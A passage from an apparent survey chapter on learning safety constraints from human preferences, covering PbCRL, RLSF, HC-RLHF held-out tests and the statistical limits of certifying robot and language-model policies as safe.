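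With RLSF, whether an error in the cost model gets corrected depends on its direction. If the model underestimates the cost of a place, the policy goes there, the evaluator labels what happens, and the estimate improves, but if it overestimates the cost, the policy stays away and no new labels arrive. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why their policies became too cautious when training kept only recent feedback. An overestimate is fairly harmless while the robot avoids the place, but a change of route or task could send the robot through it, and nobody has checked the cost model there. Novelty sampling can also miss differences that matter to people. If a person in a wheelchair and a parked bicycle produce the same binary code, a trip past the person won't count as new once the robot has passed the bicycle.

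The answers from selective querying are also a poor basis for judging the finished policy. If 30% of the trips that people saw were unsafe, the rate across all trips could be different, because the method picked trips that were novel or hard to judge. Conversely, many safe trips near one well-studied corner give little information about the rest of the city. The safest remedy is to test the policy on a separate set of trips, drawn at random from the conditions in which the robot will work and judged by people whose answers aren't used in training. Most of these trips will be uneventful, so judging them uses up some of the time that selective querying saved.

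## Policies that satisfy the learned constraint and break the real one

People's labels on new trips show how often a robot behaves unacceptably. Whether the robot meets a limit on expected cost also depends on how bad the unacceptable trips are, and labels and comparisons contain little information about that. In some of Li and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, a policy satisfies a limit learned from preferences but goes well over the real one, even though the cost model classifies most runs correctly.

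### Four runs, two averages

Suppose a robot makes four runs with true costs of 2, 4, 10 and 100, and the threshold is 20. The average cost is 29, so the policy breaks the constraint. Now suppose a learned cost model gives the same runs costs of 2, 4, 10 and 25. The model ranks the runs correctly and places the right three below the threshold. But the average of its costs is 10.25, so the policy passes a check against the learned constraint.

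More answers of the same kind would hardly help. Error-free comparisons show only the order of the runs, which is already right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, error rates can also show the size of a gap, but only if it is no more than a few units. A person would pick the wrong one of the two worst runs about three times in ten million if the gap were 15 and practically never if it were 90, so telling these cases apart would take millions of judgments of the same pair. The training loss for this pair is already about 0.0000003 at a learned cost of 25, so training would do very little to raise that cost to 100.

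The framework in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general test for such cases. Data are sufficient to answer a question only if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. Both sets of costs above fit all the error-free comparisons and labels, but the policy violates the constraint under one set and satisfies it under the other. The data are therefore enough to determine which of two runs is better, but not whether the policy's average cost satisfies the constraint.

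Li and colleagues say that true safety costs are often lopsided in this way because one accident leads to others. A robot that hits an obstacle is likely to end up in a bad position and hit more. As a result, most runs have low costs and a few have very high ones, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. When they applied a standard Bradley-Terry cost model to 5,000 simulated runs, the learned costs were spread fairly evenly around their average. The learned average was below the threshold, but the true average was above it.

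### Pushing unsafe costs upwards

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), trains the cost model on a loss with three parts. The first is the usual loss for comparisons. The second uses safe and unsafe labels, with a change to the formula for unsafe runs:

P(run is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ĉ − δ))

Here Ĉ is the run's learned cost, on a scale where the limit is 0, and δ is the width of what the paper calls a dead zone. The standard model sets δ to 0 and assigns a run with a learned cost of 1 a 73% probability of being unsafe. With δ at 1, that probability drops to 50%, so an "unsafe" label produces a larger loss and training raises the cost almost twice as strongly. This effect weakens only once the unsafe run's learned cost is well above the limit.

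Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, this gives unsafe runs higher learned costs than the standard label loss at every later step of training. The tail therefore becomes heavier, but they don't prove that it becomes as heavy as the true one. The push depends only on a run's learned cost and its label, so a run with a true cost of 21 and another with a true cost of 100 get the same push if their learned costs are currently equal. The comparisons can then rank the two runs, but they still don't determine how far apart their costs are.

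The third part of the loss, the variance term, favours cost models whose outputs vary more. Training a policy on nearly identical costs is slow because they don't show which behaviour to change. In one navigation task, the policy's cost halfway through training was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. By the end the costs were almost the same, although the policy trained without the term earned less reward. Making the term's weight ten times larger made training unstable. The term therefore seems to help optimisation more than it helps the cost model match people's views, since it spreads the costs out regardless of what people said.

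The cost model first learns from 18,000 queries about runs collected in advance, then from another 2,000 about the policy's own runs while the policy trains. In two navigation tasks with cost limits of 20 and 35, policies trained without this second stage had average costs of 22.70 and 37.48. With it, the averages fell to 18.50 and 34.86, within both limits.

During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts δ by comparing the violation rate in people's labels with the rate in the cost model, which is the share of runs it assigns a cost above zero. If people label 30% of runs unsafe and the model assigns only 20% a cost above zero, the model underestimates the risk, and δ should rise. But this calibration counts unsafe runs without measuring how bad they are. In the example with four runs, the violation rate is 25% under both the true and the learned costs, so calibration would leave δ unchanged,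 even though the learned average is about a third of the true one.

### Results on simulated robots

The main tests use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a small robot drives to a target while avoiding obstacles, and a new target appears whenever it arrives. Each collision adds one penalty point, and runs of 1,000 steps should average at most 20 points. The Button task adds moving obstacles and wrong buttons, and its limit is 40 points. Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and allowed every method that learned from feedback 20,000 queries.

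The table includes a policy trained on the true costs as a reference. The standard Bradley-Terry method adapts the cost learning of Safe RLHF to robots, and RLSF is the classifier of safe and unsafe moments from the previous section. Learned costs should be at most 0, except for RLSF's, which should be at most the true limit. The last column gives the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the learned costs would have to move to match the distribution of true costs.

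| Task | Training method | Return | True cost | Learned cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (limit 20) | True costs | 23.50 | 20.70 | – | – |
| Goal | PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 0.50 | 16.8 |
| Goal | Standard Bradley-Terry | 24.26 | 26.97 | 0.12 | 42.7 |
| Goal | RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | 89.52 | 68.1 |
| Button (limit 40) | True costs | 8.96 | 38.25 | – | – |
| Button | PbCRL | 8.73 | 37.51 | −0.12 | 44.3 |
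| Button | Standard Bradley-Terry | 9.01 | 50.78 | −0.51 | 78.8 |
| Button | RLSF | −2.01 | 4.26 | 78.04 | 165.5 |

The standard Bradley-Terry result on Button is a clear false pass, because the policy's average learned cost is below the limit but its true cost is 27% above it. On Goal, PbCRL produces a small error in the other direction, where the policy is safe but a strict check would reject it because its learned cost is 0.50.

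On Button, the standard cost model's predictions were right 82% of the time and those of PbCRL's model 80%, so anyone who chose between them on accuracy would have picked the one that led to the unsafe policy.

RLSF errs heavily towards caution. On Goal, it assigned an average cost of almost 90 to runs whose true cost was about 8, and the robot gave up most of its reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLSF's tendency to overestimate cost, which Chirra and colleagues had already identified and which gets worse when people judge whole runs.

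The Goal policy slightly exceeded the limit, at 20.70, even when trained on the true costs. No preferences were involved, so this excess comes from training. It is small compared with the standard method's excess of almost 7.

PbCRL's averages also hide differences between seeds. On Goal, the average is 18.50, with a spread of 2.03. If this spread is a standard deviation and the results are roughly normally distributed, about 23% of policies trained this way would exceed the limit. The same calculation gives about a third for Button and nearly half for the task with a limit of 35. A company deploys one policy, so it can't tell from a good average across training runs whether that policy is safe.

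The best evidence that the underestimated tail causes the violations comes from varying δ alone. On Goal, the true cost was 28.05 with δ at 0, 27.46 at 0.1, 18.50 at 1 and 16.49 at 2. The explanation is less convincing in some other tasks. In one walking task, the standard model kept its policy within the limit, at 4.91 against 5. In a driving task with a blocked road, Li and colleagues report that the standard model's policy broke the limit, yet its distance was 6.0, almost the same as PbCRL's 5.9. Either something else went wrong there, or the distance doesn't capture the part of the distribution that matters.

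### When nobody can look up the true cost

The experiment relies throughout on true costs, which are available only because the simulator counts collisions. A program used this count to produce the comparisons and labels for the robot tasks, and the runs collected in advance came from an agent trained on the true costs. Li and colleagues also used the true distribution to show that a δ of 1 worked better than 2. An engineer with a real delivery robot could try both values but would have no true distribution to compare the results with. Lowering the threshold for the standard model also reduced the true cost, though with a worse balance between cost and reward, but the engineer wouldn't know how far to lower the threshold.

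The main remaining check is to have people label fresh runs of the finished policy, then compare the share of unsafe runs with the cost model's prediction. This can reveal that the model misses many unsafe runs, but it can't establish the average cost. For example, if the limit is an average of 20 collisions per run, a robot with no collisions on 95% of its runs and 500 on each of the others breaks the limit with an average of 25, though only 5% of its runs are unsafe. A robot with 22 collisions on 45% of its runs and 10 on the rest averages 15.4 and satisfies the limit, though people would label almost half its runs unsafe.

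If labels are the only evidence, it seems more honest to state the constraint as a cap on the share of unsafe runs, which labels measure directly. A single cap would ignore severity, so a company might set a separate, much lower cap for serious incidents. People would then need to recognise serious incidents, but not to say how many minor ones each is worth.

Asking people different questions could recover some of the missing information. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, even error-free preferences can reveal how large the differences between outcomes are if people choose between lotteries instead of single outcomes. Suppose one robot incurs a penalty of 10 on every run, while another incurs a penalty of 2 on nine runs out of ten and has a disaster on the tenth. If the disaster's penalty is 25, the second robot averages 4.3 and is better. If it is 100,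 the second robot averages 11.8 and the first is better. A person's choice therefore gives information about the size of the disaster's penalty. But people may overweight rare disasters, as in the simulations by Tung and colleagues, and a model that leaves this out would misinterpret their choices.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares language model policies by first-order stochastic dominance rather than by average cost. This test requires the new policy's costs to be no higher than a reference policy's at every rank. If the reference policy's four runs cost 2, 4, 10 and 25, a policy with costs of 1, 3, 8 and 20 passes. Errors in the costs don't change the result if they keep all the runs in the right order, so underestimating the tail wouldn't affect it. However, the test shows only that the new policy is safer than the reference policy, which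 may itself break the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues use a weaker version in training, which adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new policy is better and requires the total to reach a target. A policy with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 30 improves on the reference by an average of 4 and could meet that target, even though its worst run is worse than the reference's. The authors acknowledge that their measure doesn't certify dominance by itself. They can give the highest costs more weight, but those costs still come from a learned model, which may be least accurate for the highest costs.

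### If the answers contain mistakes

Li and colleagues assume error-free feedback, but they also tested the effect of errors by adding noise to the simulated preference labels and measuring the distance between the learned and true costs on Goal. For PbCRL, the distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% noise and 36.8 with 10%, still better than the standard model's 42.7 with clean labels. With 30% noise, it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's 79.6.

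This suggests that occasional labelling mistakes are tolerable, although the results include only distances, not whether policies trained on the noisy labels stayed within the limit. Noise is also a poor model of disagreement between evaluators. If half of them think a robot may pass within a metre of a pedestrian and half don't, their answers differ systematically, and collecting more answers won't resolve the conflict.

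### Asking how much worse

Papadimitriou and Brown learn about severity by asking a demonstrator to compare the gaps between groups of runs. In the four-run example, the true gap between the two worst runs is 90 and the gap between the runs with costs of 4 and 10 is 6, a ratio of 15. The faulty cost model has gaps of 15 and 6, a ratio of 2.5. A demonstrator who said the first gap was about 15 times the second would expose the error.

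Their method assumes that the task reward is known and that each constraint subtracts an unknown penalty from it. For each feature, the algorithm has to find out whether it is a constraint at all and, if so, how large the penalty is. It samples possible answers with the same kind of random walk as Bayesian REX. To reflect the stated gaps, the authors add a margin m to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B) − m))

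Here R is a run's average reward per step, including penalties. The better run's R must now be at least m higher for the model to give it at least a 50% chance of being preferred. PbCRL's dead zone has the same mathematical form, but it applies one shift to all unsafe runs, while these margins can differ between groups. The method infers the penalties for each of several sets of margins and keeps the set whose gaps best match what the demonstrator said.

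In a navigation task with two forbidden regions, the true penalties were 10 and 100. The algorithm was given 60 good runs, 60 bad ones and 60 very bad ones. Without margins, it identified both constraints but underestimated the larger penalty. Its estimates improved considerably when the authors added margins specifying that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

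Papadimitriou and Brown's method also located the boundary of a constraint accurately. For a simulated running robot with a boundary at position 8, the method's mean squared error was 0.073, or a typical error of about 0.3. A method that learned from demonstrations had a mean squared error of 69.74 and tended to put the boundary near the robot's starting position. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because their method received 100 good and 100 bad runs, correctly sorted, while the other received 200 runs that all counted as good.

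In the navigation task, the ratio of four came from the true rewards, so the experiment shows what the algorithm can do with accurate information about severity, but not whether people can supply that information. Many people would probably agree that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than scraping a tree branch, but their estimates of how much worse could differ widely.

The model assumes a single set of penalties and a single set of gaps, so it can't represent disagreement between people. If one person says that a collision is 4 times as bad as a near miss and another says 40 times, the engineer has to choose one number or average them, and the average of 22 matches neither view. The posterior wouldn't widen to reflect the disagreement, because it describes uncertainty about one person's constraint.

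### Learning from people who want different things

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that people have different goals but share the same safety rules. One passenger may want a fast ride and another a slow one, but neither wants to hit anybody. Nobody labels safety separately, so each comparison reflects both a person's own goal and the shared rules.

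The shared rules can still be recovered if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough. Suppose personal goals are worth at most 1 unit per step in either direction. Over 64 steps, they can change the difference between two runs by at most 128 units. If the penalty for a single unsafe step is larger than 128, everyone will prefer any safe run to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited answers will then also score every safe run above every unsafe one. Their experiments used a penalty of only 10, because larger ones made it hard for the agents to explore. The theorem's condition therefore didn't hold in all their tasks, and some simulated users may have preferred an unsafe run that served their goal well.

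The proof doesn't extend to matters on which people disagree. Suppose 80% of answers come from people who rank three options A, B, C, and 20% from people who rank them C, B, A. Option A wins 80% of its comparisons, B wins half and C wins 20%. A single reward model learns the order A, B, C, the same order it would learn without the minority's answers. Lin and Brown prove that this happens whenever one group's share of the data is large enough. In their setting, people disagree only about goals, but the same arithmetic applies when they disagree about a safety rule. If most evaluators see nothing wrong with squeezing past a wheelchair but wheelchair users do, a policy could satisfy the learned constraint while breaking the one that the people most affected have in mind.

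Lin and Brown use a neural network to infer what kind of goal a person has from a batch of that person's answers, because a single reward model could favour the majority's goals. The method learns a separate behaviour, or skill, for each kind of goal, and all the skills should respect the shared rules. For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at each step to maximise only the task reward. Combinations of safe skills should also be safe, provided that safety means avoiding particular states and actions.

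In six simulated environments, the two versions of this method committed 2–3% as many violations as an agent trained on the task reward alone, and achieved 92–93% of the performance of a method with access to the true safety signal. Giving one kind of goal ten times as much data as the others made little difference. A program again supplied the answers. Randomly flipping some of them increased violations but hardly changed task performance, so someone monitoring only task performance would get no warning.

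If people share a cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Suppose three pedestrians would accept at most 5, 10 and 30 seconds of crowding per trip. All three reject a trip only when crowding exceeds 30 seconds, so the method aims for 30 seconds as the consensus limit, and a policy that meets it may be unacceptable to two of the three.

Switching between skills can break even this limit. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a limit of 1. One skill has a cost of 1 at the first step and the other has a cost of 1 at the second, so each is acceptable by itself. A policy that switches from the first skill to the second after one step has a total cost of 2. Keeping one skill for the whole run avoids this but restricts what the robot can do.

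Checking the result is also harder than with PbCRL. One version of the method discards the learned reward before training the skills, which leaves a policy but no cost model or threshold to test it against. The authors suggest asking people for further preferences about how the policy behaves. Whoever runs that test has to decide which people to ask, and has to report their answers separately so that the average doesn't hide a minority's objections again.

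## A held-out safety test for language models

Researchers could compare PbCRL's learned costs with true ones because a simulator counted the robots' collisions. No such count exists for the harm done by a language model's answers, so a developer who wants to check thousands of answers usually has to rely on a learned cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test. Its method, HC-RLHF, measures the trained model's average cost on prompts not used in training and returns the model only if a cautious estimate of that average is low enough.

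A language model fits the framework used for robots. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the model is the policy. Each trajectory has only one step, so discounting doesn't matter. The constraint limits the average cost of a response over the prompts that users send.

### Separate scores for help and harm

HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful response and a refusal is the safer one. Annotators asked to pick the better response overall must weigh help against harm themselves, and they don't all do it the same way. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single overall judgement. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model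 on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements, then trained the language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

Safe RLHF ran this process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the later rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added those prompts to the training data. The share of harmful responses to a set of evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as labeled by human annotators rather than the cost model. But Safe RLHF has no step for deciding whether a newly trained model meets its constraint.

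### Permission to return nothing

The test in HC-RLHF comes from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Most machine learning algorithms return whichever solution scores best on the data. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

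Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution algorithm a produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable. The probability is over the data, so if many developers collected data in the same way and each ran the algorithm, on average at most a share δ of them would get an unacceptable solution. Some datasets are too small or noisy to support any safe choice, so the algorithm must also be able to return "no solution found".

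Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. They set g to the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, and it could find safe improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned worse treatments, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

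Thomas and colleagues make clear that the framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In HC-RLHF, a learned cost model defines undesirable behaviour, so the test also misses any harm not reflected in the annotators' comparisons.

### From held-out prompts to a verdict

HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. It then trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

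average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

The threshold τ plays the same role as d did for robots. The extra term compensates for costs looking too low on the training prompts. K depends on δ, the batch size, the number of test prompts and two multipliers, 4 and 2, that Chittepu and colleagues chose because they worked well in practice. With δ at 0.1, training batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, the average cost in training has to be about 2 units below the threshold.

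After training, the candidate answers each of the m test prompts and the cost model scores the responses. The test then calculates an upper bound on the true average cost with Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that the spread of the costs is itself an estimate:

U = average + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the test costs, and t is about 1.28 when δ is 0.1 and m is large. With a threshold of zero, HC-RLHF returns the candidate if U is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more prompts.

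Suppose a candidate has an average test cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 4.

| Test prompts | δ | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1 | −0.02 | Model returned |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | +0.06 | No solution found |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | +0.05 | No solution found |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Model returned |

The candidate's measured average is the same in every row. It fails with 1,000 prompts because they provide too little evidence, so the failure doesn't show that the candidate is unsafe.

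HC-RLHF can return an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above zero while U is at or below zero. U is then below the true average, so the upper bound has failed, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. This guarantee doesn't depend on how training went, the choice of K or the network's internals, but it does require a valid bound and test prompts that are independent of each other and of the candidate.

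δ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, which is different from the chance that a model which passed is unsafe. If a developer's training always produces models slightly above the threshold, up to 10% of them will pass, and every model that passes will be unsafe. Retraining until something passes also weakens the guarantee. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing on fresh prompts, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the old test prompts is worse, because they gradually become training data.

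### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times with the smallest model, resampling a dataset of 1,000 each time. The threshold was zero and δ was 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test and also met the constraint on a large separate dataset.

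Even if the true failure rate is above zero, 30 trials can easily produce no failures. If the rate is p, the probability of 30 clean trials is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The result excludes only failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised limit of 10%. Excluding rates above 1% would take 299 clean trials. The calculation also assumes independent trials, but these trials resampled one pool of data and started from one base model.

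Every candidate was safe, so the test never had an unsafe one to reject. The trials show that training with a wide margin produces models with low learned costs, but they provide little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones. A more direct experiment would run the test on candidates whose average cost is slightly above the threshold and count how many pass.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced a model that met the constraint at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few. One success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because HC-RLHF trains for a lower cost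 than Safe RLHF at the same threshold. Safe RLHF might have done equally well with a stricter threshold.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare the two Llama models' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, 55 to 30. These results suggest the gains extend beyond the cost model's own scores, though the judge is another language model.

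### What does a cost of zero mean?

The proof as printed works only for a threshold of zero. Chittepu and colleagues define g as the average cost minus τ, but the listed steps of the test calculate the upper bound U from the raw costs and compare it with zero. If τ is −4, a candidate with an average cost of −1.5 and an upper bound of −1 would pass, although its average is 2.5 units too high. Subtracting τ from every cost before calculating U corrects the error. The five-threshold comparison doesn't depend on this error, because the researchers judged the models against the intended limit on separate data.

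A harder problem is that HC-RLHF's cost scale has no fixed zero point, because HC-RLHF drops Safe RLHF's labels of harmful and harmless responses and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Adding an arbitrary amount to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that this amount can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

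In the worked example with 4,000 prompts, adding 0.1 to every cost moves the upper bound from −0.02 to +0.08, so the model fails. Whether the model passes therefore depends on the network's starting weights and other training details, which are unrelated to what people consider harmful.

Latham and Moharrami note that a constraint relative to a reference model avoids the problem, and HC-RLHF's test could use one. The old and new models would each answer every test prompt, and the tester would subtract the old model's cost from the new one's and apply the upper bound to the differences. Any amount added to all of a prompt's costs would then cancel out. The insulin experiment already measured harm this way, relative to the current treatment. A pass would show that the new model is less harmful on average than the old one, as measured by the cost model. The developer would still need labels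 to show that either model is acceptable.

### One severe response in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a model's responses have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −0.3. The average cost is about −0.1, and the model passes a test with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1 about 95% of the time. If it produces a million responses a day, about 10,000 of them are severely harmful. The test is working correctly, because the average is below zero.

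*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "safety compensation". In one of its experiments, nearly half of a model's responses were unsafe, but its average cost was already below the threshold, so more training under a limit on average cost made it no safer.

To fix this, they replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that an extremely harmless response counts the same as a borderline one. The model with 1% severe responses then has an average cost of 0.2, no matter how harmless the other 99% are. A held-out test could also use these adjusted costs, with a limit of 0.05, for example. A limit of zero would require every response to be safe, which no sample can establish.

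*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging over responses, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones in the average.

In their later work on stochastic dominance, Chittepu and colleagues let the developer choose how much the worst responses count. They use spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the costs in which higher costs never get less weight than lower ones. In this example, equal weights give the ordinary average of about −0.1, while putting all the weight on the worst 1% gives 20. A medical service might choose a weighting close to the worst-1% measure, and a general assistant one in between. But in a test with 4,000 prompts, the worst 1% is only 40 responses.

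### Changing prompts and lopsided costs

The guarantee assumes that the prompts users send after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that language changes and that people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model has an average cost of −0.5 on ordinary prompts and 7.5 on prompts designed to make it misbehave. If 5% of prompts are designed this way, the overall average is −0.10. If their share rises to 7%, the average becomes +0.06, and the same model no longer meets the constraint. An increase of this size seems plausible, because users who find a successful attack tend to share it.

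The t-based bound also assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed. This is usually reasonable with thousands of responses, but it can fail when a very small share of them accounts for most of the total cost. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 2,000 and all the others have costs close to −0.1. The true average is +0.1, so the model should fail. But if a sample of 4,000 contains none of the extreme responses, the measured average is about −0.1 with hardly any spread, and the model passes. This happens 67% of the time, although the test is meant to limit false passes to 10%.

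A cost model trained on comparisons will rarely output a value as high as 2,000, so the approximation is probably acceptable for learned costs. But this gives little assurance about the real harms if the cost model has compressed them, as the standard model did for the robots.

Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires known limits on the cost. If costs lie between −20 and 20, this version adds about 0.68 to the average of 4,000 responses, compared with 0.08 for the t-based version when the standard deviation is 4. Under this version, the candidate with an average of −0.10 would need about 184,000 test prompts to pass.

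### Having people read the held-out responses

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two examples of cost-model mistakes that more test prompts wouldn't reveal. In the first, a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response as unsafe. It did the same with a response that refused to help somebody obtain data from government databases and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The cost model seems to react to alarming words, which suggests that harmful responses without such words could get low costs.

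The most direct remedy is to have people label the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts. The proof behind the test still holds unchanged if g is redefined as the share of responses that people call unsafe, minus an allowed share. Labels also make the statistics easier because each one is either 0 or 1, so there are no rare extreme values for the sample to miss. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.7 percentage points to the unsafe rate measured on 4,000 responses. If people label 80 of them unsafe, or 2%, the upper bound is 3.7%, and an exact binomial calculation tightens it to about 2.3%. At 30 seconds per response, the labelling takes about 33 hours, which is practical for a model that a company is about to release.

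This would also settle the question of the zero point, because an allowed share of 3% means the same thing whichever cost model the developer used. Severe harms would need a separate, lower limit, as with the robots.

A developer who can't afford thousands of labels can have a language model judge most of the responses and use people to measure the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies how to certify that a model's share of unsafe responses is below a limit when the judge is imperfect, and includes a test on Alpaca-7B responses from the Safe RLHF data that already have ground-truth safety labels. The basic arithmetic shows why the judge's errors matter. Suppose the judge flags 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If it flags 6.5% of all responses, the true unsafe share is

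(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

The same observation implies an unsafe share of 3.3% if the rate of wrong flags is actually 4%, and 0.7% if it is 6%. When harmful responses are rare, small uncertainties about the judge matter more than almost anything else, so people have to label many safe responses as well as unsafe ones. They should label the new model's responses, because a judge that was accurate on an older model may make different mistakes on the new one.

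Human labellers agree on safety about two thirds of the time, so the measured share could depend heavily on who does the labelling. Having several people label each response would at least show how much of the verdict depends on disputed cases.

### What the newer theory guarantees

Several papers from 2026 prove results about training language models under constraints. Most of these results concern the training process and can't replace a test of the finished model.

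Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both use a primal-dual method, which trains with an adjustable penalty λ. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that standard proofs for such methods cover the average over all training steps, while developers release the model from the last step. Their simplest example has two numbers, x and y. One is updated to increase the product xy and the other to reduce it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, x and y spiral outwards. After 100 steps they are 64% further from the solution than at the start, although their average over the run is only about a quarter of the starting distance away. A language model could similarly swing between too cautious and too permissive, and training could end at either extreme.

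The paper's method adds a prediction of the next step to each update, which damps the swings. If training could choose any policy, the last model would converge to the best one that meets the constraint. With a neural network, it converges near that model, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof uses the learned constraint. A related result for the fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits how far the best solution of the training problem can exceed the threshold, but a real training run may not find that solution.

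In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) remove the learned reward and cost models. Instead, they ask people at every training step for comparisons and for judgments of whether individual trajectories are harmless. Their bound on constraint violation therefore refers to the preferences themselves, provided that people's answers follow a known statistical model, but it again covers the average over training steps. Even in their test problem, with 10 states and 4 actions, the first of their two algorithms needs more than 5,000 answers per training step if 64 people judge each comparison. The answers in this test came from simulated evaluators.

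A developer could use any of these methods to train a candidate for the held-out test, because the test's proof does not depend on how the candidate was trained.

Latham and Moharrami come closest to certifying the result of training. In their setting, one group's preferences define what the policy should maximise, while a second group's average welfare must stay above a minimum. The people most exposed to a harm could form the second group, so that a majority couldn't outvote them. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the minimum by a margin calculated to cover the difference between learned and true welfare scores. If it can't find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it returns none. Any policy it does return meets the true constraint with high probability, which HC-RLHF does not guarantee.

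The assumptions are demanding, however. People's scores must be a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley-Terry model must hold, and the required minimum must be set on a scale with a known zero point. The developer must also know the distribution of prompts and be able to calculate exact averages over all possible responses. Even then, the guarantee applies only to an average, so it doesn't cover individual prompts or responses, or a change in what users ask.

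Even when the assumptions hold, the margin can be too wide to use. In its basic form it grows roughly with e^(2B), where B is the upper limit on the overall size of the feature weights. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment on a later version of the Safe RLHF data, with helpfulness as the constraint, the fitted weights had an overall size of about 116. Since e^232 is more than 10^100, no realistic number of comparisons could bring the margin below its maximum of 2B, or 232. By comparison, the experiment raised the average helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65, which was its aim. It used an algorithm without the margin, and Latham and Moharrami say that its learned scores don't establish that the policy meets the constraint in the wider population.

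## Keeping safety rules fixed while preferences are learned

In the methods described so far, people's answers determine at least part of the safety limit, so misinterpreting them can make an unsafe policy look safe. Engineers can avoid this risk when they already know the limit and can write it down. For example, the law requires a full stop at a stop sign, even though some drivers would rather roll through. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) have engineers write the safety rules and use people's comparisons only to choose among the ways of obeying them.

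### A rule with a margin

The engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian nearby. It must always keep 2 metres away from the person, and eventually reach the crossing:

always (distance ≥ 2) and eventually (position ≥ 0)

Position here means metres past the near edge of the crossing, so it is negative while the car approaches.

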